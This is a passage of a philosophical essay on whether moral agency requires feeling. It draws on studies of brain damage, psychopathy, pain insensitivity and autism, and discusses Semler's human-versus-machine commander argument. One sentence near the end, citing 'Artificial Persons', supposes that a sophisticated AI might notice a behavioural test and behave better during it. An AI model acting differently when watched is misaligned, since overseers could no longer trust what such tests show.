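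The review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* includes a comparison of 13 people with frontotemporal dementia and 19 healthy people. The people with dementia were more willing to do harm, even in easy dilemmas, which Koenigs's patients had answered normally. Perhaps they had lost their grasp of the rules as well as their feeling. But the disease spreads and damages many abilities, so it is hard to tell from these patients what feeling contributes by itself.

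Prefrontal damage also doesn't make people cool reasoners. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In an earlier study, patients with this damage refused more unfair offers than other people did, although refusing cost them money. Koenigs and colleagues attributed this to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that altered emotional responsiveness is too simple an explanation for both this result and the patients' answers to the moral dilemmas. The game was played for real money, as the paper points out, while the dilemmas were imaginary, so we don't know what the six patients would have done in a real one.

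In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with damage to this region, 15 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people chose between resting and working to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for someone else. The 25 patients put in less effort than either comparison group when the reward was for someone else. However, damage towards the side of the region made people more helpful than those with damage elsewhere in the brain.

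Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy*, tested whether patients with this damage avoid empathy when they have a choice. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people, so they were at least as willing as the others to try to empathize. But Scheffer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy before playing the ultimatum game. Participants without this damage then gave more money to partners they believed were suffering, but the patients did not.

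These two experiments suggest that the patients can turn their attention to someone's suffering when prompted, but are less likely to be moved when they simply come across it. This difference would matter in a hospital, because a doctor won't always have a form or other prompt to consider a patient's pain.

### Does accepting a sacrifice show concern for others?

Many psychologists explain people's answers to these dilemmas with a *dual-process account*, associated above all with Joshua Greene. It holds that we have a fast emotional reaction against pushing the man off the bridge, and that we use slower, more effortful reasoning to count the lives we would save. On this account, Koenigs's patients say yes more often because their emotional reaction is weak and less likely to override that reasoning.

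Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that researchers usually infer how participants reached an answer from the answer itself. Researchers count a yes as reasoning about consequences and a no as an emotional reaction, but a participant may have guessed, made a mistake or followed some other moral view. Quinlan and Cohen add that the most influential brain-imaging study compared different scenarios rather than different answers. It showed that emotional scenarios engage areas linked with emotion, but not that people who say yes use different areas from people who say no.

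The account also predicts that people who are tired, distracted or in a hurry will accept fewer sacrifices, because counting lives is supposed to take effort. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled experiments testing this, with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant, even for personal dilemmas alone. This does not undermine what Koenigs and colleagues found about their patients, but it makes it riskier to explain that finding as reasoning without emotion.

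Guy Kahane and his co-authors worry instead about the word "utilitarian" in the patient study's title. Utilitarians think we should do as much good as we can, giving everyone's welfare equal weight. A man who says he would push a stranger off a bridge to save five workmen may care a great deal about the workmen, or he may just mind killing the stranger less than most of us would. We can't tell which from his answer.

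In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this in four online studies, with 194, 283, 190 and 232 Americans. They compared people's answers to personal dilemmas with other signs of concern for people in general. If accepting a sacrifice expresses such concern, people who accept it should also be more generous to strangers.

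People who accepted sacrifices did not show more concern for the greater good in their other answers. They tended to be more lenient about ordinary dishonesty, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year (*r* = .25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). When participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus, those who accepted sacrifices offered slightly less of it to charity (*r* = −.12). They were no more likely than others to think that rich people should help those in poor countries, and they did not judge it more wrong to buy a new car instead of giving the money to people in need. They scored higher on a questionnaire on psychopathic traits in most of the studies, but adjusting for those traits did not reveal any hidden concern for the greater good.

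Most of these correlations are weak, so they don't show that people who would push the man are generally callous. A test with real money was also inconclusive. Participants could give away part of a bonus of up to $1, and how much they gave was unrelated to their answers to any of the dilemmas, including those about giving to charity. The participants did not have brain damage, so the results apply to Koenigs's patients only by analogy. Even without that analogy, the patients' willingness to sacrifice one person is not evidence that they had become more concerned about everyone else.

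Kahane and colleagues also found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to put the greater good before their own family, for example by saving an important peace negotiator rather than their mother. But they were less willing to make sacrifices themselves. A man who is weakly attached to his mother may not favour her, but that doesn't make him care about the people the negotiator would help.

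A later paper, *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, therefore separates willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others from impartial concern for everyone. It cites studies of people who gave a kidney to a stranger, a highly impartial act. These donors had more empathic concern than other people and were better at recognising fear in faces, which is evidence against the idea that impartiality comes from feeling less. An unfeeling machine might still be impartial, but its lack of feeling would not by itself make it so.

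### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation, poor self-control, and little guilt or empathy. Psychopaths often do things that other people recognise as wrong. If they don't know that these things are wrong, feeling may be necessary for moral knowledge, as we would expect on Véliz's view. If they know but don't care, feeling may instead be what gets people to act on their moral knowledge.

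Older experiments suggested that psychopaths don't know right from wrong. Most people distinguish breaking a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, from a moral wrong, such as hitting the waiter. In several studies, psychopaths tended to treat the two alike. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) doubted that this shows a failure to understand right and wrong. They gave 21 dilemmas, like those Koenigs's patients had answered, to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men.

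The psychopaths had the flat emotions that the comparison required. In a standard stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in both other groups but not significantly in theirs. Yet the three groups' answers did not differ reliably, and all three judged it worse to push a man to his death than to kill him by pulling a switch. The psychopaths also did not differ significantly from the other groups in how important they thought it was to keep promises or not to steal. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can make normal moral judgements without normal social emotions, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

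Both parts of that conclusion call for caution. The study included only fourteen psychopaths. In four of the dilemmas about harming one person for the good of others, they were 20% to 40% more permissive than the other groups, and differences of that size might have been reliable with a larger sample. Men in a forensic hospital also have an incentive to give respectable answers, and asking them whether stealing is wrong does not remove that incentive. The experiment did not measure whether the psychopaths cared. Cima and colleagues inferred from their crimes and flat emotions that they did not, but the non-psychopathic offenders had also committed serious crimes.

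Later work has not settled the matter. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 sets of results from 4,376 people and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that studies asking directly about right and wrong had found no consistent deficit in psychopaths. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* calls the evidence quite mixed, though psychopaths often do as well as others at classifying acts like theft as wrong and acts like charity as right.

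Psychopathy has several components, which may be one reason for the disagreement. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that four components of the standard clinical checklist relate to moral decisions in opposing ways, so they can cancel out in a total score. In an experiment described in *Psychopaths and blame*, Aharoni and colleagues asked offenders to sort wrongs into moral and conventional ones and told them that exactly half belonged in each category. Total psychopathy scores did not predict mistakes, but scores on the emotional component did.

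Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance on that task. *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that a clever person can pick up the patterns in how others use moral language without relying on his own judgement. If so, a psychopath might answer correctly by knowing what other people call wrong, much as Véliz imagines the moral zombie doing. A sorting task can't distinguish him from someone who sees why it is wrong to hit the waiter. Hills's standard for moral understanding would be a better test, since it requires him to explain in his own words why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases.

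Some of the disagreement may come from the questions. Koenigs and Cima both asked participants what they *would* do, not what would be right. The title of another paper, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, states the difference. Kahane and colleagues similarly found that participants with more psychopathic traits were more likely to predict that they would actually carry out the sacrifice (*r* = .37). A weaker relation remained (*r* = .21) after the researchers controlled for how wrong participants thought it was. Two people could therefore agree that smothering the baby is wrong, while the one with more psychopathic traits would be more willing to do it.

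That fits the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, although some evidence suggests a problem with their standards too. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. People with psychopathic traits seemed to differ from others both in what they accept and in what they think society accepts. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. The study asked separately about frightening people and physically injuring them, and found that psychopathy did affect participants' judgements.

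On balance, psychopathic people seem more impaired in caring than in knowing, though their knowledge may have gaps where it concerns other people's distress. Their lack of caring may not be fixed. Scheffer and colleagues cite studies in which psychopathic offenders showed little empathy on their own but did show it when researchers encouraged them to.

People who distrust unfeeling machines sometimes compare them to psychopaths. Both lack the restraint that feelings such as pity give most people, but a psychopath can still want money, enjoy power and lose his temper. An unfeeling machine would not have those temptations. Psychopathy does suggest that someone can know what is wrong without wanting to avoid it, so whoever builds a machine to make decisions at the bedside can't assume that it will want to avoid what it knows is wrong.

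### People born unable to feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain from a burn or a broken bone. They are the closest human test of Véliz's claim that a being must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. If the claim is about physical pain, they should have trouble understanding other people's injuries.

Brain imaging suggests that pain-insensitive people respond to other people's injuries much as anyone else does. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, describes a study by Danziger and colleagues in which pain-insensitive and ordinary participants observed other people's pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which usually respond to others' pain, became active in both groups. Among the pain-insensitive participants, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about affective empathy had more activity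 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region damaged in Koenigs's patients. In another study by Danziger and colleagues, the more empathetic pain-insensitive participants also had a stronger response in a rear part of the cingulate cortex when they looked at faces in pain.

*Pain suffering and the self* adds that pain-insensitive people feel distress when they see pictures of bodily damage, and that people born without a limb respond in the insula when they see someone else's corresponding limb being hurt. Its explanation is that a person can be distressed by thinking about what is happening to someone else, without remembering the sensation. In these people, inference seems to serve part of the purpose that Véliz assigns to experience.

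Neither brain activity nor distress shows that someone judges pain accurately, though. A woman who has never felt pain could learn that a grimace or a scream means something hurts badly. But if she saw a hand caught in a car door, without seeing the person's face or hearing a sound, she would have to work out how much it hurt from what she knew about hands and doors. A doctor faces the same difficulty with unconscious or stoical patients, and her own memory of pain might well help her. A doctor who cannot feel pain might be kind and still give such patients too little morphine.

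The test is also less severe than it looks. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition. They had normal intelligence and a full range of emotions, including painful ones. They know what it is like for something to be bad, even if they have never felt physical pain. Véliz requires only minimal experience, so she can say that their grief or loneliness meets her requirement.

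That reply saves her view, but it makes physical pain less important than her examples suggest. Like the zombie that is hurting the woman's foot, a pain-insensitive man has never felt anything like her pain, yet few people would deny that he can treat it as a reason to move. Unlike the zombie, he has suffered in other ways. His case is evidence that people can extend their understanding from one bad experience to a very different one, but not that someone who has had no bad experiences could come to understand them.

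### Autism and concern for reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that concern for reasons can sustain moral agency without empathy, using autism as her example. She compared autistic people with psychopaths. If both lack empathy but autistic people are often conscientious, then a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths indifferent to others. An autistic woman who misses the signs that a colleague is upset may still take care to treat him fairly because she thinks everyone's interests count. She resembles Kant's philanthropist, who helps from duty after his sympathy has gone.

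Elisa Aaltola (2014), by contrast, defends affective empathy. Someone who agrees with her can reply that the comparison treats two abilities as one. Not noticing that a colleague is upset is a failure of cognitive empathy, and a person who fails to notice may be very distressed once somebody tells her. If psychopaths can read other people's feelings but are not moved by them, while autistic people are moved but can't always read them, then affective empathy might be what makes the moral difference, and autism would be evidence against Kennett's view.

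Autism is more consistently linked to lower cognitive empathy than to lower affective empathy. In *Associations among autistic traits, cognitive and affective empathy, and personality traits*, autistic adults without intellectual disability scored lower than others on cognitive empathy and on some parts of affective empathy, but not on affective empathy overall. *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents* found no significant difference in affective empathy among autistic adolescents, adolescents with behavioural difficulties and a comparison group. These results support the reply to Kennett.

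But other studies do find lower affective empathy in autistic people. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* compared 34 autistic people with 33 others and found that both affective and cognitive empathy were lower in the autistic group. *Empathy and Autism* reports that autistic people rated themselves lower on average at sharing other people's feelings. The gap was large for positive feelings and about half as large for negative ones, which matter most in decisions about pain. The paper also found that affective empathy varied much more among autistic people than among others, and that some autistic people may have exceptionally high levels.

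The findings conflict partly because researchers define empathy differently. According to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, some measure compassion for the sufferer, others measure the observer's own distress, and others combine the two. An autistic man who finds someone's crying almost unbearable might score high on distress but low on compassion. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* also discusses the possibility that the differences come from *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings that often accompanies autism. Most of these studies rely on self-report, so someone who feels a great deal but can't name it could appear to feel little.

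Many autistic people therefore have ordinary affective empathy, so autism as a whole can't be used to show what morality is like without it. But Kennett's argument requires only that some people share little of what others feel and are still moved by moral reasons. Given the wide variation, such people probably exist, autistic or not, but average scores can't identify them. Researchers would have to find individuals with low affective empathy on several measures and then study how they treat others.

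The people in Kennett's example would still have feelings. A man who never shares other people's distress may be indignant about injustice or ashamed when he breaks a promise. His concern for reasons may itself be a strong feeling. At most, then, the example would show that moral agency is possible without *empathy*. It would leave open whether moral agency is possible without any emotion. That would count against the view that a good decision-maker has to suffer with the patient, but not against Véliz, who requires sentience rather than empathy.

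### When the feeling was lost

Koenigs's patients suffered their brain damage as adults. They had felt compassion and guilt for years before that, and may have been relying on moral rules they learned then. If so, their normal answers to the easy dilemmas show that a person can keep applying moral rules after losing much of the feeling, but not that he could have learned them without it.

People who suffer similar damage in childhood often do much worse. The review *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this region before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour, and that attempts to correct it fail repeatedly. This suggests that feeling matters more for acquiring a moral sense than for using one. A child who feels no guilt when he makes his sister cry may not learn from it as an ordinary child would. But early damage also leaves people insensitive to the future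 consequences of their decisions, which would make almost any lesson hard to learn.

People born without a feeling still grow up among people who have it, so nobody has ever had to work out that pain is bad in a community where no one felt any. A girl who can't feel pain can learn which things hurt, and how much people mind, from parents who shout when she reaches for the stove and friends who cry when they fall.

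A machine trained on human writing would not have to discover moral knowledge for itself either, because it would learn from people who had described what hurt them. The human cases are therefore better evidence about whether an unfeeling agent could learn moral knowledge from others than about whether it could discover that knowledge alone. Learning from others might be enough for a machine making decisions in a hospital, provided that it could apply what it learned to patients whose situation nobody had described.

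## A mechanic and a military commander

Suppose engineers build a machine that feels nothing but has learned about pain from people who feel it, and that judges new cases as well as the best of them. Suppose also that it is a genuine moral agent, though Véliz would deny this. Semler argues that we would still sometimes have reason to prefer a human, and she introduces her argument with two decisions.

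Mel's car breaks down while she is hurrying home to look after a sick cat. The mechanic must decide whether to serve her before other waiting customers, which is a small moral decision because he has to weigh her need against what he owes them. Eleanor is a front-line soldier, and her commander must decide whether to send her on an operation that may kill her. Semler thinks it matters whether the commander is human, but not whether the mechanic is, as long as Mel can plead her case to someone who will consider it properly.

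The human and the machine are equally competent in both cases. Semler therefore isn't claiming that a human commander would lose fewer soldiers or weigh the risks more wisely. Nor can we object that the human commander's feelings would distort his judgement, since he would then be less competent than the machine. The artificial commander knows that Eleanor is frightened and that her parents would grieve, and it counts both as reasons against sending her.

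Semler replaces Indifference with the narrower principle that we should be indifferent between human and artificial moral agents when moral agency is all that matters. By itself, that principle rules out very little. Someone who thinks that nothing except moral agency ever matters could accept it and remain indifferent between human and artificial commanders. Semler also admits that very few decisions are so simple. The visit to the garage might be Mel's only conversation that day, though Semler doesn't think this is enough to require a human mechanic. The case for human commanders therefore depends mostly on what else matters, and on when it matters enough to require a human.

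Our reactions to the two cases can't tell us whether the relationship is what matters, because the cases differ in other ways too. Eleanor has to obey her commander and may die, while Mel can try another garage and will at worst get home late. Someone who wants a human commander might be responding only to the danger or the lack of choice. We could separate these from the relationship by imagining a staff officer who has never met Eleanor and picks her unit from a list. The danger is the same, but there is hardly any relationship. We could also imagine a man with a spare concert ticket who has to choose between two friends. Very little is at stake, but either friend might be hurt to learn that he had never felt anything for them. This suggests that relationships can matter even when the stakes are low. But if we also want the staff officer to be human, relationships can't be the whole explanation.

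### Two differences between the agents

Semler traces her reasons to two differences. The *moral status asymmetry* is that we can wrong human agents but not artificial ones. An artificial commander could wrong Eleanor by sending her on a pointless mission, but she couldn't wrong it by lying to it. This follows from Semler's undefended assumption that only conscious beings are moral patients.

On this assumption, an artificial agent would have no interests of its own, so it would have to sacrifice itself to spare a human even a minor violation of her rights, unless other people's interests were also at stake. If the artificial commander could carry out the operation in Eleanor's place, it presumably should. We also couldn't wrong it by giving its job to a human.

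The *affective asymmetry* is that human agents feel emotions, while artificial agents have at most cognitive or functional counterparts of emotions. If someone steals from the machine, it may keep away from the thief as an angry person would, but it isn't angry. It may judge that it acted badly and wish it had acted otherwise, without feeling guilty. It can treat Eleanor's fear as a reason without being afraid for her.

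Chalmers's Vulcan, who is conscious but feels no emotion, helps separate moral status from feeling. If we can wrong her, as he thinks, a Vulcan commander would have the same moral status as a human commander but none of the feelings. If we would be as happy with her in command as with the human, our reason for preferring humans to machines has to do with moral status and little to do with feeling.

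### Can Eleanor have a relationship with a machine?

Semler first argues that some decisions require a relationship that people can't have with an artificial agent. The relationship would be unequal, because the agent would have obligations to us and we would have none to it. She accepts that people also have unequal relationships with children and animals, but says the inequality affects what kind of relationship is possible. A mother may take away her son's phone, for example, but he probably may not take hers.

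The machine also can't return our feelings. Semler imagines that Bert acts as a loving partner to Ernie but doesn't care about him at all. Ernie believes their relationship is genuine, but he would change his mind if he learned the truth. Semler thinks friendship and romance with a machine would fail for the same reason, however well it behaved. Military units, in her view, need mutual respect and trust and a feeling of being "in it together", which the machine can't share. Mel, by contrast, only needs her car fixed and her request considered.

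Bert wrongs Ernie partly by lying to him. Suppose Bert had told Ernie at the start that he felt nothing but would always treat him well. Ernie might accept this arrangement without being deceived. Bert still wouldn't love him, so Semler is right about romance. She is less obviously right about command, because a soldier might care more that her commander is honest, fair and reliable than that he is fond of her.

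Being in it together may also depend more on shared danger than on feeling. A general who weeps for his troops in a comfortable headquarters is not in it with them. The Vulcan would be in it with them if she shared their trench, because she could lose her life and everything she was working for, even though she wouldn't be afraid. If soldiers would accept her as one of them, then what they want is a commander with something to lose. On Semler's assumptions, the machine has nothing to lose, but because of its moral status rather than its lack of emotion.

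The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers a more general objection. We never observe other people's feelings directly, and our relationships depend on how people appear to us. If a machine behaves exactly like a caring friend, he argues, we should treat the relationship as we would one with a human. Semler replies that we rely on appearances among humans because we already know that humans can feel. We know that the machine doesn't return our affection, so we don't have to guess from its behaviour.

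This is a good reply in the imaginary case, where we know the machine feels nothing because Semler stipulates it. In practice we might not know, since the evidence about present systems is inconclusive and future systems may be harder to judge. The less confident we are that a machine feels nothing, the weaker this reason for preferring a human is.

Another objection is that some people already value relationships with chatbots. Some users of Replika, an artificial companion app, say they love it, and Semler doesn't think they are confused about whether it feels. She accepts that their love is sincere and that such companions can improve people's lives. But she compares their attachment to a fan's attachment to a celebrity, which can also be sincere without being mutual.

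Semler can therefore accept that the relationship is good for the user while denying that it is genuine. But if a one-sided attachment can comfort a lonely person who knows that it is one-sided, an artificial commander might give Eleanor confidence and encouragement in the same way. So Semler needs to explain why a genuine relationship matters enough in the army to justify choosing a commander on that basis.

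Perhaps a real artificial moral agent could be a better companion than Replika, because it would understand why it should keep a secret and would want its friends to be well off. Semler agrees that we could trust and rely on such an agent in ways we can't with existing apps, but she thinks it couldn't be a friend, because friends have feelings towards each other. Eleanor would still have a commander she can trust, which is a large part of what she needs.

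### Being responsible and being held responsible

Semler's other factor also applies to the staff officer who has never met Eleanor. Suppose a commander inexcusably sends Eleanor into a dangerous battle with no reinforcements. An artificial commander would be morally responsible for that decision, because it understood what it was doing and could have done otherwise. But Semler distinguishes being responsible from being *held* responsible, and she thinks people could not hold the machine responsible in all the ways they would want to.

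Her argument draws on P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observes that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it much more in the second case. He calls resentment, gratitude and guilt *reactive attitudes*, responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. He contrasts them with an objective attitude, which we take when we see someone as a problem to manage or treat.

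Blaming a machine might be useful if it made the machine behave better. But Semler thinks that when we resent someone, we also care whether he can feel guilt or shame. The machine can say that it regrets sending Eleanor and mean that it wishes it had decided differently, but if it says that it feels terrible, it is mistaken or lying.

Punishing the machine would be different from punishing a person. Semler assumes that nothing we do can wrong it, so she thinks we should treat it in whatever way produces the best results. We could reprogram it repeatedly, destroy it, or even punish it in advance or for things it hadn't done, without needing to ask what it deserved. That looks very like Strawson's objective attitude, although the machine is supposed to be a fully responsible agent. Its responsibility would still mean something, because Eleanor could demand an explanation from it and criticise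 its reasons.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024) describe a related problem, which they call the *vulnerability gap*. *The Vulnerability Gap*, Technomoral Futures' description of a doctoral project that the two supervise, presents it as an imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect. Vallor and Vierkant are mainly concerned with large systems in which responsibility is spread among many people and machines, while Semler applies the idea to individual agents. When Eleanor tells a human commander what his order did to her, her words may hurt him. They can't hurt the machine, although it can take in every word and revise its plans.

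### The retribution gap

Semler also relies on an argument by the legal philosopher John Danaher, whose *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separates compensating victims from punishing wrongdoers. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, the law could make its manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or a public insurance fund could pay. Punishment is harder to arrange, because on a retributive view only someone culpable deserves it. The robot lacks the moral capacities that culpability requires, and its makers may have been unable to foresee what it would learn to do.

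Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when they lose out by doing so, and punish more severely when the offender is more to blame. As robots cause more harm, he expects people to keep looking for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it. He calls this mismatch the *retribution gap*. Something like it may already have occurred near Phoenix, where people slashed the tyres of self-driving vans and threw rocks at them, apparently in retaliation after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg.

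Semler's case is different. Danaher sets military robots aside, has in mind machines that are not moral agents, and isn't arguing against using robots. Semler's artificial commander is a moral agent, so there is a culprit, but punishing it raises the problem Véliz saw in locking up a robot. Retributive punishment, as Danaher defines it, has to harm the wrongdoer or set back his interests, and Semler's machine has no interests. But an agent can have interests without having emotions, at least if Chalmers is right about the Vulcan. If the Vulcan recklessly got Eleanor killed, a court could take away her freedom and end her scientific work. So the wish to punish gives us a reason to prefer a commander with interests, which is not quite the same as one who feels.

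It is also unclear how much weight this wish deserves. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to explain the intuitions behind it in a way that gives us less reason to trust them. If it succeeds, the retribution gap may still be a reason to expect public anger, but it is a much weaker reason to keep machines out of command. That would not show that guilt is unimportant, because Eleanor's parents might want the commander to be sorry even if they had no desire to see him in prison.

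### Can a corporation feel guilty?

Corporations may already be unfeeling moral agents of the kind Semler imagines. In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, Hess (2018) argues that a firm can meet even demanding Kantian standards of moral agency without being conscious. It can act on principles it has given itself and draw on its members' empathy when necessary.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that corporations can have reactive attitudes too. Suppose an oil company causes a spill because of how it is organised, and no single employee is to blame. The company can come to believe that it is responsible, turn its attention and its anger on its own failures, compensate the people it harmed, and change whatever caused the spill. In their view, this is guilt in every respect that matters to our practices. If a company can have this kind of guilt, an artificial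 commander presumably could too.

Semler accepts that corporations and machines could do everything that guilt does. But she thinks people would still want *someone* to feel bad about the spill. That may be why executives sometimes take responsibility in person, so that the public has an individual to blame. We already hold corporations responsible while leaving the more personal moral decisions to people, and Semler counts this in favour of her view.

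However, we may want executives to feel bad mainly because, in humans, feeling guilty is evidence of concern and of better behaviour to come. An executive who announces reforms and then enjoys a cheerful dinner probably doesn't care much about the spill, and he may let the reforms lapse once the newspapers stop covering it. An artificial commander would be calm however much weight it gave to Eleanor's life, so its calm would not be evidence either way. We would need other evidence, such as how it behaves when it could get away with repeating the mistake. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that experimenters can run such tests far more easily on a machine than on a human, although a sophisticated system might notice the test and behave better during it.

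To find out whether feeling guilty matters apart from what it indicates, we have to imagine a case where we already know everything it could indicate. Suppose two commanders have made the same terrible mistake. Both admit it and make whatever amends they can, and we know for certain that neither will repeat it. One feels awful and the other feels nothing. Many people would still think better of the one who feels awful. This gives Semler some support, though our reactions may be unreliable because we are used to treating a lack of remorse as a warning.

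### Walzer on dirty hands

Semler also expects a commander to feel the weight of a *correct* decision. *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973) is the best-known defence of a similar idea. Walzer takes the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre and uses it for cases where a leader does wrong by doing what he ought to do.

In Walzer's main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. While negotiating in the colony's capital, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician has committed a moral crime, and that feeling very bad afterwards isn't enough. His willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt is the only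 evidence he can give us that he is still a good man.

This argument may not require a leader who feels, because Walzer explains guilt in terms of belief. In his milder example, a candidate can win an important election only by making a corrupt deal. If the candidate hesitates merely because the deal makes him feel unclean, Walzer says, "His feelings by themselves are not important." It matters that he has reasons for his reluctance. Walzer also says that a good man will feel guilty after making the deal, and explains that "he will believe himself to be guilty". An artificial moral agent could have that belief, and could have had the scruples beforehand.

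Walzer does expect the belief to hurt. He says that overriding a moral rule for good reasons causes pain, and should. He imagines a man who joins a firing squad although he believes the prisoner is innocent. Some of the rifles contain blanks, so nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. Walzer concludes that if this comforts the man, he never seriously believed the execution was wrong. As with the cheerful executive, this treats distress as a sign of belief. That is reasonable for a human, but a machine could believe something just as firmly without feeling distress.

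Walzer's argument also applies to fewer decisions than Semler's. If Eleanor's mission is justified and she has accepted the risks of being a soldier, her commander may do nothing wrong by sending her. He would then have reason to be sad, but he wouldn't be guilty. He would resemble a figure Walzer takes from St Augustine, the melancholy soldier who thinks that killing in a just war is terrible but not wrong.

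But when the execution is not wrong, Walzer approves of the blanks, because they spare innocent men from feeling guilt they don't deserve. Handing the decision about Eleanor to a machine could do the same for her commander. If the order is right, preferring a human commander partly means preferring that someone suffer despite having done nothing wrong.

Semler has assumed that the machine decides equally well, so she can't argue here that guilt keeps leaders from doing terrible things too easily. That would be a good argument in practice, and Bernard Williams valued reluctance in politicians for much the same reason.

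Walzer also doesn't think private suffering is enough. He discusses Max Weber's picture of the political leader as a tragic hero who gives up his soul to do what his office requires. Walzer objects that such a man decides for himself how much he must suffer for his crimes. He may tell everyone how heavy his heart is while he sends other people to die, and we may suspect him of hypocrisy or masochism. Walzer thinks a leader's suffering sometimes needs to be publicly expressed and limited, so that he undergoes a definite penalty and can then have clean hands again. A commander who is miserable in private but never admits his mistake to Eleanor has given her very little.

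### What guilt does for the soldier

Suppose Eleanor comes back from the operation badly injured, and an inquiry finds that her commander should not have sent her. She is entitled to an explanation, an apology, medical care and compensation. She may want the commander to be removed, and she will want the army to stop sending people into battle without reinforcements. The army could do all this whether her commander was a human or a machine. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations, and an unfeeling agent could carry out that duty too.

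The human commander could also be ashamed when he visits her in hospital. This might matter to her because his decision changed her life, and she wants it to have affected his too. People who have been harmed often need to work out how to think of the person responsible, and seeing his shame may help her decide whether to forgive him or go on resenting him. She might not know what it would mean to forgive the machine.

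These benefits are real, but smaller and less certain than the others. Most people in Eleanor's position would probably rather go without the commander's shame than without medical care or an honest explanation. Some would not want him to visit at all. His guilt could even burden her if he came to be comforted.

If Eleanor dies, neither the commander's guilt nor an apology can comfort her, though they may still matter to her parents. She might also have had a claim, while she was alive, to a commander who would mourn her. Many soldiers might find it easier to go into danger if they believed their commander would mourn them. But a commander who only *seemed* likely to mourn would help Eleanor just as much until she found out the truth. To explain why the feeling must be real, Semler needs to claim that Eleanor has an interest in being valued by someone who feels, and not only in believing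 that she is. That is plausible, since most people would not want to be happily deceived about whether their friends cared for them. But it is more plausible for friends than for a commander she may hardly know.

### A human who answers for the machine

Perhaps Eleanor could have both a machine's judgement and a human's remorse. Suppose the artificial commander draws up the plan and a colonel answers for it. He meets the soldiers beforehand, visits the wounded and faces an inquiry if the plan was indefensible.

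As with Camilla and the dismissal letter, a lot depends on whether the colonel makes the decision himself. If he can reject the plan and gives the order, Eleanor can have a relationship with him and can properly resent him, but the machine is only an adviser. If the machine's orders take effect without him, he is apologising for a decision he didn't make. He may be sorry about what happened, as a father may be sorry about something his adult son did, but he has no reason to feel guilty about the choice of Eleanor.

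He might still be guilty of something else, such as putting the machine in charge without testing it. Danaher accepts that we can blame one agent for what another does if the first had enough control or influence over the second. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, similarly argues that the responsibility gap between a commander and a military robot depends on how autonomous the robot really is. The more the machine decides for itself, the less we can blame the colonel for its decisions.

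*When to fill responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) proposes conditions for calling on someone to fill such a gap. Among other things, the harm must be more than trivial, there must be reasons to call on that particular person, and there must be no other way to achieve the same good. A colonel who volunteered to oversee the machine might meet these conditions if Eleanor's parents needed a person to acknowledge what had happened. If a fund can pay them and an inquiry can explain their daughter's death, the colonel is needed only for what the fund and the inquiry can't provide. He can listen to the parents and grieve with them, which is valuable even if he can't feel guilty for a choice he didn't make.

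### How many lives is a commander's grief worth?

Everything so far assumes that the human and the machine decide equally well. Suppose instead that human commanders lose 20 of every 1,000 soldiers in a year of fighting, while artificial ones would lose 18 and achieve the same results. If the army kept human commanders, Eleanor would have a commander who would grieve if she died, but she would also face an extra 1 in 500 chance of dying that year.

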